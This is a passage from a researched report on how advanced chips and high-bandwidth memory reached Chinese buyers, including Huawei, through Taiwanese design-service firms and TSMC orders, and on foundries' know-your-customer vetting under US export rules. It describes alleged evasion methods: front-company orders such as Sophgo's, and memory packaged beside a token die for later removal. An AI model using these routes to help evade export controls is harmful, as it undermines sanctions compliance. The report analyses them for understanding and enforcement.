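That is more than twice the 4,800 threshold for category 3A090.a. Even if the figure refers to 4-bit numbers, the TPP is 5,120. The 2023 rule exempted chips not designed or sold for data centres only if their TPP was below 4,800, so use in a car would not have exempted the chip. Commercial Times cited chip manufacturers who considered about 800 TOPS industry-leading for a car and saw no need for much more. At 8 bits, 800 TOPS gives a TPP of 6,400, still over the threshold. A redesign that only cut performance would have had to bring the chip below 600 TOPS at 8 bits.

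Alchip's finance chief, Daniel Wang, said at an earlier investor briefing that he expected a Chinese automotive customer to add to growth in 2026, according to 魏志豪 of the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The customer's chip project then moved quickly after the reported refusal. By the briefing on the second quarter of 2025, Alchip had completed prototypes of a driver-assistance chip and expected it to be among its three largest sources of revenue from 2026, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025).

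Quartr's summary of the next year-end briefing adds that the Chinese automotive business "overcame geopolitical challenges" and began mass production, and that a next generation was in development. Its summary of the briefing on early 2026 says that volume production was under way and that management expected the automotive business to be a top contributor to revenue in the first half of the year.

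Li Auto's own schedule is consistent with this. In May 2026, ChinaEVHome's *Li Auto CEO Says In-House Chips Face ‘Money-Burning’ Criticism* (2026) reported that the company's first in-house chip, the product of a five-year effort, had entered mass production. A week later Arteris (2026), which licensed Li Auto the circuitry that moves data around the chip, announced that the new L9 Livis car used the processor. It also confirmed the 5-nanometre process and gave the car's total computing power as 2,560 TOPS, equal to two M100s.

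Schumacher and the M100 are almost certainly the same project. Both are 5-nanometre driving chips from Li Auto, the M100 is the company's first, and the timing of Alchip's move into production fits. However, Gasgoo and Arteris don't mention Alchip or name the foundry. It is reasonable to infer that Alchip supplied the finished chip and TSMC made it, but none of the companies has confirmed this.

It is harder to work out how the chip got past the refusal. Even after the redesign, its advertised performance was evidently too high to escape the 2023 thresholds. The advertised figure may overstate the chip's TPP, as it would if Li Auto counts operations that the chip skips when one of the numbers is zero. The refusal may have concerned some other feature of the design. BIS may also have allowed the revised chip under a licence or an exception, since a chip in 3A090.a needs permission for China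 but isn't banned outright. Moving to another advanced foundry wouldn't have avoided the controls, because the foreign direct product rule would apply there too.

Li Auto is now turning its M100 chip into a business of its own. On 13 July 2026 it registered a wholly owned company to handle everything from architecture to production, according to *Li Auto занялась производством микросхем* (2026). By September it had fitted the M100 in its L9, L8 and L6 models and was discussing sales to other companies, but had announced no supply agreement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Li Auto Reportedly Takes The Xpeng Route*, which cites the Chinese outlet 36kr. On 16 October, Li Auto announced that its chip subsidiary would raise 1.625 billion yuan. Li Auto will keep 74.01% of the subsidiary, and the money will help it find customers outside the car industry.

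Selling the M100 outside the car industry would weaken the case that Alchip made for car work. An AI processor is just as sensitive when its first buyer is a carmaker, and Gasgoo describes the M100 as a chip for running AI models on a device. Once Li Auto sold it to others, Alchip would have to rely on Li Auto to know the end use, much as it relied on Phytium to say who bought Phytium's processors. All of these plans were made before the limits on Chinese orders at TSMC took effect on 19 November 2026.

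### Global Unichip's Chinese clients

Less regional data is available for GUC. China accounted for 33% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2024, ahead of the United States at 29% and Japan at 15%, according to a November 2024 TrendForce report citing GUC's website. GUC's revenue for all of 2024 was about NT$25 billion. If China's share held for the full year, GUC earned about NT$8.3 billion there, or roughly US$260 million, well above the US$162 million that Alchip earned from all of Asia outside Japan. By this measure, GUC did more Chinese business than Alchip, though it is closer to TSMC and appears less often in accounts of Chinese chips.

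The type of work matters more than the amount. Commercial Times reported that GUC's major Chinese clients mainly used mature manufacturing processes and made consumer products, which US rules on AI chips don't target. GUC said it had no customers for HBM products in China at the time. If accurate, this rules out the most sensitive kind of order at that time, but not orders for AI chips that use ordinary memory or projects that GUC had already finished.

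There is little sign that US law took many clients from GUC, and none that GUC adopted a policy of leaving Chinese work. TSMC lists mainland China among the places where GUC has a presence. GUC's non-Chinese business has grown. Its total revenue rose 93% in the first half of 2026, to NT$25.3 billion, and its turnkey revenue in the second quarter nearly tripled from a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Quartr attributes growth in early 2025 to turnkey work and US demand, and growth in early 2026 to cloud and automotive customers.

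If GUC's Chinese revenue had stayed at NT$8.3 billion a year since 2024, China's share of its revenue would have fallen from 33% to 24% in 2025 and to about 16% in the first half of 2026, without GUC losing any Chinese clients. This is only an illustration, because Quartr's 2026 summary has no regional split and some of the automotive customers could be Chinese.

### Which Chinese AI designers used these firms?

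Alchip and GUC generally describe their clients to investors by region and type of chip, though Phytium was an exception. In early 2021, Alchip told investors about its other Chinese projects without identifying who designed the AI chips among them.

A prospectus from a Chinese AI chip company going public would be better evidence, because investors want to know whether the company can get its chips made. It is unclear whether any such prospectus names Alchip or GUC. Companies sometimes list suppliers under labels such as "Supplier A", and a Chinese designer that fears US restrictions has good reason to do so. If a prospectus did name either firm, the type of contract would still need checking. A design-service firm listed as a large supplier probably sold finished chips under a turnkey order, while one that charged only for layout may be too small to be listed.

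### Billing addresses and engineers

Regional revenue also depends on how a company assigns clients to regions. Alchip publishes the shares without saying whether they follow the billing address, the delivery address or the home of the parent company. If it uses the billing address, a US$50 million order that a Shanghai designer placed through a California subsidiary would count as North American. In 2025 that order would have moved five percentage points of revenue to North America from Asia Pacific, which had only 8%. An order through Singapore would probably have stayed in Asia Pacific, but a reader who took that category to mean China would have classified it correctly only by coincidence.

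Revenue shares are also a poor measure of new projects, because a Chinese client's engineering fees are small compared with revenue from shipments to an American cloud company. Alchip's Asia Pacific share rose in early 2026 because of work it had begun well before 2025, when the share was at its lowest.

Alchip's staff shifted away from China more slowly than its revenue did. Nearly all of its engineers were in China in 2021, and it still did much of its design work there when it began earning most of its income in America soon afterwards. It opened a design centre in Malaysia in 2023. In June 2025 it announced new centres in Da Nang and Hanoi, Vietnam, and a second office in Japan, as Evertiq reported.

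Rajendiran (2025), in *Alchip's Technology and Global Talent Strategy Deliver Record Growth*, put Alchip's Vietnamese team at 30 engineers, with plans for 70 to 80 by the end of 2025, and its Malaysian team at 20, with plans for about 50. He expected more than half of Alchip's engineers to be outside China by the end of that year. According to Quartr, by the briefing on the first quarter of 2026 Alchip had most of its design resources outside China and was hiring aggressively in Japan, Malaysia and Vietnam to reduce geopolitical risk.

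Vietnam and Malaysia alone can't account for Alchip's majority outside China. Rajendiran's figure of about US$2.5 million of revenue per employee implies that Alchip had roughly 650 employees in 2024. Even if Alchip met its targets, the two countries would have had at most 130 engineers. The rest of the majority must be mostly in Taiwan and Japan. Alchip could still have a large minority in China, possibly a couple of hundred people.

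Alchip could have reached that majority without closing an office in China. Shen said in June 2025 that the company aimed to double its global design capacity, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Alchip Technologies Broadens Global Design Capabilities*. If a company doubles its staff by hiring only outside China, the Chinese share halves without anyone in China leaving. The data site Craft lists a general manager for Alchip's China business unit and offices in Guangzhou, Hefei, Jinan and Shanghai, though such listings are often out of date.

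The move probably has more to do with American customers than with Chinese ones. Rajendiran linked it to the 86% of revenue that came from North America in 2024, and to protecting clients' designs and complying with international rules. A cloud company paying for a 2-nanometre accelerator has reason to worry about engineers in China handling the layout, whether or not Alchip also serves Chinese clients. Fewer engineers in China would therefore be weak evidence that Alchip has given up Chinese clients, since a team in Japan or Malaysia could lay out a Chinese company's chip just as well.

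## How did chips and memory reach Huawei through other companies' orders?

Alchip's known Chinese clients, including Phytium, dealt with it under their own names. Huawei couldn't do that at TSMC, because US rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since September 2020. By outside estimates, TSMC still made between two and three million dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) of the kind Huawei uses in its AI accelerators. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies but denies ever dealing with Huawei.

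Most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei needed came separately from the chips. Samsung sold it to Chinese buyers before a US ban took effect at the end of 2024. The Taiwanese design-service firm Faraday reportedly shipped a smaller amount to China in early 2025, inside chip packages.

### A TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator with several dies in one package, and found that TSMC had made one of them. Such firms can usually recognise a foundry's process from the size and shape of the transistors and wiring. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's package and die. It sells its results to subscribers, so the public knows of the finding mainly through Reuters.

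One of Reuters' sources, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia, said that TSMC notified the US government after learning of the finding. An AFP story in Fortune (2024), citing an unnamed Taiwanese official, reported that TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. TSMC then halted shipments to that customer and alerted the US and Taiwanese authorities, which the official called "proactive". TSMC seems to have reported the problem quickly, but only after an outside laboratory found what its own checks had missed.

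The official didn't name the customer, but on 26 October the technology news site The Information identified it as Sophgo, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B. TSMC was well placed to make the comparison because it has the layout of every chip it manufactures.

Sophgo replied on its website the next day that it had complied with all laws, had never had any business relationship with Huawei, and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it. I know of no published copy of the report. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. TSMC declined to comment on Sophgo, but said that it hadn't supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, had contacted the US Commerce Department itself, and wasn't aware of being under investigation. TSMC's statement about supplying Huawei can be true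 in the sense that it never knowingly sold to Huawei, even if Huawei received the dies.

A match shows that two dies have the same design, but not how they reached Huawei, which Reuters could not determine. It does make an innocent explanation difficult, because an accelerator's main die has to fit its maker's package, memory and software. Huawei could hardly have built its leading AI product around another designer's surplus chips. Huawei also didn't need someone else's design. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 7-nanometre Huawei accelerator that was due for production at TSMC in 2020, before US rules intervened.

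The most likely explanation is that Sophgo knowingly placed the order for Huawei. Someone may instead have used Sophgo's name or account without its management's knowledge. No court has considered either explanation.

Sophgo's large order for an AI die probably looked ordinary because it fit what outsiders knew of the company and its affiliates. Sophgo had a business of its own, and its website listed research centres in more than ten cities. It was affiliated with Bitmain, a large Chinese maker of cryptocurrency mining machines, and the two companies shared a co-founder, Micree Zhan. In August 2024, a Taiwanese think tank, the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emergency Technology, had written that Bitmain aimed to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

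In 2021, in an earlier case that did not involve Huawei, prosecutors in New Taipei raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting chip engineers and conducting research there. Four Taiwanese defendants pleaded guilty and were fined.

### The November 2024 letter and the Entity List

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China if they were made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes and could be used in AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters story. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, which is faster than publishing a rule but binds only the company that receives it.

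The order affected many companies besides Sophgo. *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the Chinese companies that had depended on TSMC to manufacture their designs, and said ByteDance had worked with TSMC on AI chips. Such companies would have to weaken their designs or find a foundry not subject to US rules, which ruled out Samsung and Intel.

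The letter could also stop a turnkey order that a Taiwanese design-service firm placed for a Chinese client, but only if TSMC knew where the chips were going.

On 15 January 2025 the US government put Sophgo and companies linked to it on the Entity List. There were 27 additions that day, 25 based in China and two in Singapore, according to *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (Freifeld, 2025). The US listed ten of them on the grounds that their AI research would advance China's military modernisation. Another had helped to develop lithography equipment, and the other 16, including the Sophgo units, were involved in developing advanced chips.

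The government said it listed those 16 companies because their chips furthered Chinese weapons and surveillance systems and because the companies posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not accuse each one of supplying Huawei. As with Phytium, it needed only reasonable cause to believe that a company posed a risk. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security also described companies such as Sophgo as acting "at the behest of Beijing" to build up China's own chip production. Sophgo did not immediately respond to Reuters about the listing and still denied on its website any direct or indirect dealing with Huawei.

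BIS published its rule on approved and authorized chip designers on the same day. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, described Sophgo more bluntly than the listing had. He called it Huawei's "front company" and wrote that Huawei had used it to obtain "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024. His committee has access to officials, but the letter is not a legal finding.

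### How many dies did TSMC make?

No one has published TSMC's shipment records, so every figure is an estimate. The best known come from CSIS, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. Heim gave his figure to Reuters. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which SemiAnalysis published in April 2025, put the total at 2.9 million.

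| Source | Date | Dies | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | March 2025 | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials | CSIS itself adds "if true" |
| Heim, in Claims Journal | April 2025 | Nearly 3 million | His research on Chinese AI | The news report gives no calculation |
| Patel and colleagues | April 2025 | 2.9 million | The firm's own industry model, with about US$500 million of wafers bought through Sophgo | The model's inputs aren't public |

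The estimates of nearly three million may not be independent. They appeared about a week apart, and analysts in this small field often talk to the same people. CSIS's "more than 2 million" is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict them.

CSIS gives the 910B's die an area of 665.61 square millimetres and estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer. Two million dies would fill 25,000 wafers, and 2.9 million would fill about 36,000. If TSMC charged US$500 million for 36,000 wafers, each wafer cost nearly US$14,000, and every die had to work to reach 2.9 million. At an assumed price of US$10,000 per wafer, the same money would buy 50,000 wafers, which hold four million dies. Just under three-quarters of those would have to work. The SemiAnalysis figures for money and dies are therefore consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same firm.

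SemiAnalysis had raised its estimate sharply in about half a year. In the autumn of 2024, it wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, a relatively low volume compared with what SMIC, China's leading foundry, made for Huawei. Five thousand wafers, for example, would hold about 400,000 dies, roughly a seventh of its later estimate. By April 2025 the firm had concluded that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in Huawei's accelerators. As evidence, it said that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and its successor, the 910C, and that every one contained TSMC dies. The firm didn't give the number of samples, and a handful bought at one time could all come from the same stock.

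Each 910C needs two dies, so CSIS's two million dies would make at most one million 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. Patel and colleagues calculated that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, assuming no losses. If only 75% of both products survived packaging, the totals would fall to 600,000 and about 790,000.

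The dies mattered to Huawei mainly because they arrived while SMIC was struggling. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. They thought both numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC dies, and in September 2025 they expected Huawei's stock of those dies to run out within nine months.

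### The US inquiry into TSMC

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. Two unnamed people said TSMC could face a penalty of US$1 billion or more to settle the case (Reuters report carried by The Japan Times, 2025). They said export control regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis's estimate of US$500 million in wafers would put the maximum fine at US$1 billion, which may explain why it matches the reported figure.

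TSMC's possible liability doesn't depend only on Huawei. Heim told Reuters that, judging by the design, TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China. The published figures support him. Patel and colleagues wrote in April that a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs delivers 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. Each 910C therefore manages about 781 trillion, and each of its two dies about 391 trillion. That count already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the die's TPP is:

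TPP = 391 × 16 ≈ 6,250

That is above the 4,800 threshold for 3A090.a, and the die's performance density, about 9.4, is well over the 5.92 limit. Once the October 2023 thresholds took effect, TSMC would have needed a licence to ship this die to Sophgo even if Sophgo had wanted it for itself. Earlier shipments fell under the 2022 rule, which also set a minimum speed for exchanging data with other chips, and the published figures don't show whether the die reached it.

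What Sophgo told TSMC about the die's performance isn't publicly known. If Sophgo understated it, TSMC could argue that Sophgo had deceived it, which might reduce a penalty. But the die's large size would still have given TSMC a reason to ask questions.

TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department, which declined to comment. Reuters reported that no public action had been taken. It said Commerce usually sends the company a proposed charging letter with the dates and value of the alleged violations, and the company has 30 days to respond.

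Reuters's sources described only a possible penalty, though Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". The precedent Reuters cited suggests that a final figure could be much lower than the ceiling. In 2023 the American hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay US$300 million over shipments to Huawei worth more than US$1.1 billion, or about 27% of their value. At the same ratio, TSMC would pay about US$136 million on US$500 million of wafers. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" a month before the report.

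As of late November 2026, neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a charge or a settlement. The inquiry may still be open, or the department may have dropped it without saying so.

### PowerAIR, the customer TSMC could not place

In early 2025 TSMC cut off another customer, the Singapore company PowerAIR, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the South China Morning Post. Other outlets repeated the story. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties*, TSMC reviewed its clients after the Sophgo discovery, could not identify the end user of the chips PowerAIR had ordered, and reportedly presumed a possible connection to Huawei.

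Some of the coverage suggested a stronger claim. Taiwan News wrote that the client review had found a TSMC chip in a Huawei AI processor, which seems to conflate the PowerAIR and Sophgo cases. Lee and Hsiao, writing for the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, more carefully noted that TSMC had not confirmed the ultimate customer. None of these accounts describes the chips PowerAIR ordered or how many it received.

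I know of no public reply from PowerAIR. According to Silicon UK's *TSMC Cuts Off Singapore Company Amidst Huawei Fallout*, the South China Morning Post could not contact the company, which had no official website and no listed telephone number or email address. That is odd for a customer of an advanced foundry, though a small designer working quietly for a few clients might also have no website. Without a second source, the record supports only that TSMC reportedly stopped serving a customer because it could not tell whom the chips were for.

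### How did Huawei get its memory?

No Chinese company could yet make enough HBM for Huawei's accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight each. Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including seven million in December 2024, after BIS announced on 2 December that it was banning sales of HBM to China and before companies had to comply fully at the end of the month.

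Most of this memory therefore left South Korea before the countrywide ban applied. Not every sale was necessarily lawful, because Huawei was already on the Entity List and a seller who knew it was the buyer could have broken export rules even before the ban. CSIS heard from industry sources that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung and "potentially via shell companies". Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory to Huawei. Samsung and SK Hynix, the other big South Korean supplier, have said they stopped dealing with Huawei, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki, an industry forum.

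The allegation against Faraday concerns the months after the ban. The December 2024 rule restricted HBM sold on its own. HBM that was already packaged with a processor could still go to China, provided the processor stayed under the performance limits. Patel and colleagues described in April 2025 how companies allegedly used this:

1. CoAsia Electronics, the sole distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied a type called HBM2E to Faraday.
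2. Faraday had SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, put the memory in a package beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die.
3. Faraday shipped the finished package to China.
4. Buyers there could melt the solder and recover the memory.

They also believed the solder was deliberately weak so that the memory would come off easily. If so, the logic die's only purpose was to turn a restricted product into a permitted one.

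The published evidence is circumstantial. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in early 2025, immediately after the ban, as one would expect if the account were right. But revenue doesn't establish what was in the packages or what buyers did with them, and Patel and colleagues published no teardown to support their account. It also includes no comment from Faraday, CoAsia or SPIL. I know of no government agency or major news organisation that has independently confirmed it.

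By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that the shipments had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal after they disclosed the scheme privately in January and publicly later. The ban covers HBM2E, which exceeds the ban's limit on bandwidth per square millimetre. Patel and colleagues wrote in September that the ban covered only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but that conflicts with the account of the scheme, because nobody would need to disguise memory they could sell openly.

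The amount that came through Faraday was probably small next to the stockpile. Samsung's direct sales account for 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, which leaves 1.6 million for all other suppliers and routes. Even if all of those had come through Faraday, they would have been enough for 200,000 910C chips, before packaging losses.

It is less clear whether this was illegal. In April Patel and colleagues called the shipments "technically allowed", but in September they listed the same scheme as an instance of HBM smuggling. The answer would depend largely on whether a package with a token processor counted as a processor, and on what Faraday knew about its buyers' plans. Grunewald and Akula (2026) treated the question as open in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, and urged BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly violated the controls and to warn chipmakers about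 packages that make memory easy to remove.

### Who ordered, and for whom?

Reports often use "shell company", "front company" and "intermediary" interchangeably. CSIS, for example, wrote that TSMC made the 910B dies for "Huawei shell companies", although Sophgo, the only customer publicly matched to those dies, had products and engineers. The cases differ in who was named on the order and what the foundry did not know.

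| Role | What the foundry doesn't know | Case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service firm with a declared client | Possibly nothing, if the firm passes on the client's name | Alchip for Phytium | Strong: Alchip discussed the client openly |
| Real designer ordering for someone else | Who will use the chip | Sophgo, allegedly for Huawei | Matching dies and a US listing, against Sophgo's denial |
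| Shell company that exists only to order | Who will use the chip, and probably who designed it | Possibly PowerAIR | One newspaper's unnamed sources |

Li Auto also counts as a declared client in its reported work with Alchip. If the US allegation is correct, Sophgo was a front company with its own business. A shell company that orders for a hidden buyer is also a front company, but it has no business of its own to serve as cover.

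Faraday doesn't fit any of these roles well. In SemiAnalysis's account, the packages went to China and nobody needed to invent a customer. Instead, the memory shipment was made to look like a processor shipment. The foundry that made the 16-nanometre die could have known exactly who ordered it without learning anything useful about the memory.

Of these intermediaries, a real chip designer is the hardest to catch through customer checks. A company with no website invites suspicion, and Phytium's state owners were in public records, but Sophgo had offices, staff and earlier chips to show a foundry. CSIS warned of the same danger under the American rules, where a designer on the US list of trusted companies might be tempted by the money to act as a "pass-through" for Huawei. Foundries have tightened their checks since the Sophgo case, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to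 Chinese designers* describes TSMC holding back some orders in November 2026 while it reviewed them.

In the best-documented case of concealment, Reuters' sources described Sophgo as ordering directly from TSMC. I know of no report that names a Taiwanese design-service firm, such as Alchip, GUC or Faraday, as an intermediary in that case.

I know of no court or regulator that has found a Taiwanese design-service firm to have broken US or Taiwanese export law in any of these cases. No authority has publicly accused Alchip of a violation. Faraday faces an allegation from analysts and a call for an investigation. The guilty pleas in Taiwan concerned Bitmain's affiliates, on charges about recruitment and research. The lack of a finding doesn't clear anyone, because BIS usually investigates in private. The public learned of its inquiry into TSMC only because two people talked to Reuters.

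## How does a foundry find out who is behind an order?

A foundry mainly asks its customer who is behind an order, then checks the answers against company registers, US lists of restricted parties and the order's paperwork. The chip's layout doesn't show who commissioned it. Since early 2025, US rules have required foundries to complete a questionnaire about some chip designers. In November 2026, TSMC reportedly began looking harder at owners, shipping routes and orders placed through intermediaries.

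### What TSMC can and can't see

TSMC can estimate a die's transistor count without the customer's help. It knows which manufacturing process it is running and can measure the die's area, so it can multiply that area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) adopted this method in its January 2025 rule. For example, if a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre (an invented figure), a die of 300 square millimetres counts as having 27 billion transistors, whatever the customer claims.

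BIS relied on transistor counts because foundries struggle to check computing power. It wrote that a chip's performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse confidential files like this one. TSMC may therefore have a chip's complete layout but not be allowed to study it.

Packaging also matters, because the customer can put two of those 300-square-millimetre dies in one package, for a total of 54 billion transistors, and may add high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC sees this if it does the packaging itself. If an outside packaging company (OSAT) does it, TSMC knows where it sent the wafers but depends on the OSAT to learn the rest.

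The packaging company (OSAT) also has limited knowledge of the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, told BIS in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) that only the OSAT could validate the transistor count. It added that the rule required the OSAT to vouch for the finished chip before receiving the wafers, so it would have to rely on the planned package design.

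TSMC reportedly made the packager part of its checks. *TSMC bans more chip sales to China*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that from 31 January 2025 TSMC would ship chips made at 16 nanometres and below only if a US-approved packaging firm packaged them or the firm that did supplied a certificate. TSMC had not confirmed this when the article appeared.

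An order's commercial records include the customer's name and address, the paying bank account, the quantity and the delivery address. On a turnkey order, nearly all of these details belong to the design-service firm. The delivery address is often that of a packaging plant, which reveals little about who will use the chips.

Other facts do not appear in the order. A customer can resell chips after delivery. A nominee can hold shares for an owner who is not named in any public register. A genuine designer can have a private agreement with a second buyer. A US congressman alleges that Sophgo had one with Huawei, which Sophgo denies.

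TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility" into who uses its chips (quoted in Jackson, *TSMC*, 2025). It added that it couldn't fully prevent diversion, "including potentially by our business partners". TSMC didn't specify which partners, but the phrase is broad enough to cover design-service firms.

Evertiq's *No foolproof method to keep AI chips away from China, TSMC warns* (2025) quoted another passage, in which TSMC gave "no assurance" that regulators would find its activities compliant. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and TSMC published this one while the US was investigating its work for Sophgo. TSMC is still right that it has no foolproof way to keep AI chips out of China, since many fabless companies legitimately sell their chips to makers of other products.

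Jackson went further, writing that TSMC says it can't tell from the design information who designed a chip. But the quoted passages concern only what happens to the chips later. TSMC normally knows which company placed the order, and it can ask that company who designed the chip.

### The 21 questions on the vetting form

The January 2025 rule added a "know your customer" (KYC) form to the EAR, as supplement no. 2 to part 743. The form applies to authorized IC designers. These companies aren't on BIS's approved list, but they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no Chinese ultimate parent and agree to supply data for the foundry to report. The form was still in the federal code in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*.

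"Yes" is the worrying answer to every question in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form* (2025). Several questions refer to the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties.

| Part of the form | What a "yes" would mean |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy of the designer (7 questions) | The designer has no website; the website's IP address is in a different region from the office; the phone number has another country's code; the email address lacks the company's domain; the address is invalid; a supposedly civilian company shares an address with a military site; or public records contradict the company's account of its business |
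| Screening (3 questions) | The designer's name or address is on the Consolidated Screening List, or its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed party |
| Owners and other parties (3 questions) | A parent, subsidiary or ultimate beneficial owner has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China; one of them is on the Consolidated Screening List; or another party to the transaction is in Macau or a D:5 country, or has its headquarters there |
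| General warning signs (8 questions) | The stated use doesn't fit the business; the quantity doesn't fit the company's size; a freight forwarder is the final destination; several forwarders in third countries are involved; the company won't answer questions about users and uses; invoices name somebody else; the company is paying too much; or money comes from an uninvolved company in a third country |

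Most of the questions about legitimacy concern a company's outward details, and a foundry can answer several of them in an afternoon with a web browser and a company register. They work best for spotting a shell company set up in a hurry and are much less useful for checking an established designer.

The questions about the order itself are harder to answer, because the foundry has to judge what is normal for a company of that size. One of them, whether the customer is overpaying, also requires the foundry to act against its own commercial interest, because it may be the one being overpaid.

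A Taiwanese designer with a subsidiary in Shanghai would have to answer "yes" to a question about ownership, but could easily explain why. A designer whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai would also have to answer "yes", and no explanation would help, because it doesn't qualify as an authorized designer.

### How does a foundry clear a red flag?

BIS treats an unresolved "yes" as a red flag, its term for a sign that a transaction may involve an unlawful end use, end user or destination. The form has a column for recording how the foundry resolved each one. Under the practice that the Bureau of Industry and Security described in the January 2025 rule, the foundry should:

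1. Investigate the circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user and the final country of destination.
2. Go ahead only if the answers resolve the concern.
3. Otherwise, ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

Some flags are easy to clear. If a designer's phone number has a foreign country code, for example, the foundry can call the office listed in the company register. Questions about ownership or end use usually need documents, such as a shareholder list or a purchase order from the designer's own client. The form doesn't specify what evidence is enough, so two careful foundries could reach different decisions about the same customer.

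A form that raises no concerns doesn't protect a foundry that has other reasons for doubt. BIS called the questions good practice and not an exhaustive list, and *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the new duties add to the existing ones. Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

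An earlier red flag, from October 2023, depended only on the chip and applied to products that combined more than 50 billion transistors with HBM. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers might misstate what their designs could do. Partly for these reasons, the newer checks put more weight on the designer's identity.

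### Owners on the Entity List

BIS also tried to extend its restrictions to companies that listed parties own. Previously, a legally distinct subsidiary was not restricted merely because its parent was listed. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) explains that from 29 September 2025 the restrictions on a listed company also covered any company in which listed parties together held at least 50%. If one Entity List company owned 30% of an unlisted designer and another owned 20%, the designer would face the same restrictions.

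Significant minority ownership by a listed party, or directors shared with one, also became a red flag that the seller had to resolve before shipping. This made ownership research harder, because the Consolidated Screening List doesn't include these affiliates and sellers have to find them themselves.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. The 50% test applies to foundries after that unless BIS extended the suspension. Either way, the vetting form partly overlaps with the rule, because it includes a question about listed parents, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. It has no question about a listed company that owns, for example, 15% of the designer.

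### The quarterly reports to BIS

A foundry that makes chips in category 3A090.a for an authorized designer, or chips that BIS presumes to be in that category, has to report them every quarter. The contents are set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* (2025). Each report includes:

- the designer's name, address and point of contact
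- the foundry's name and address at the top of every page
- the completed vetting form
- for each category of chip sold, the designer of the chip, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold to the designer that quarter

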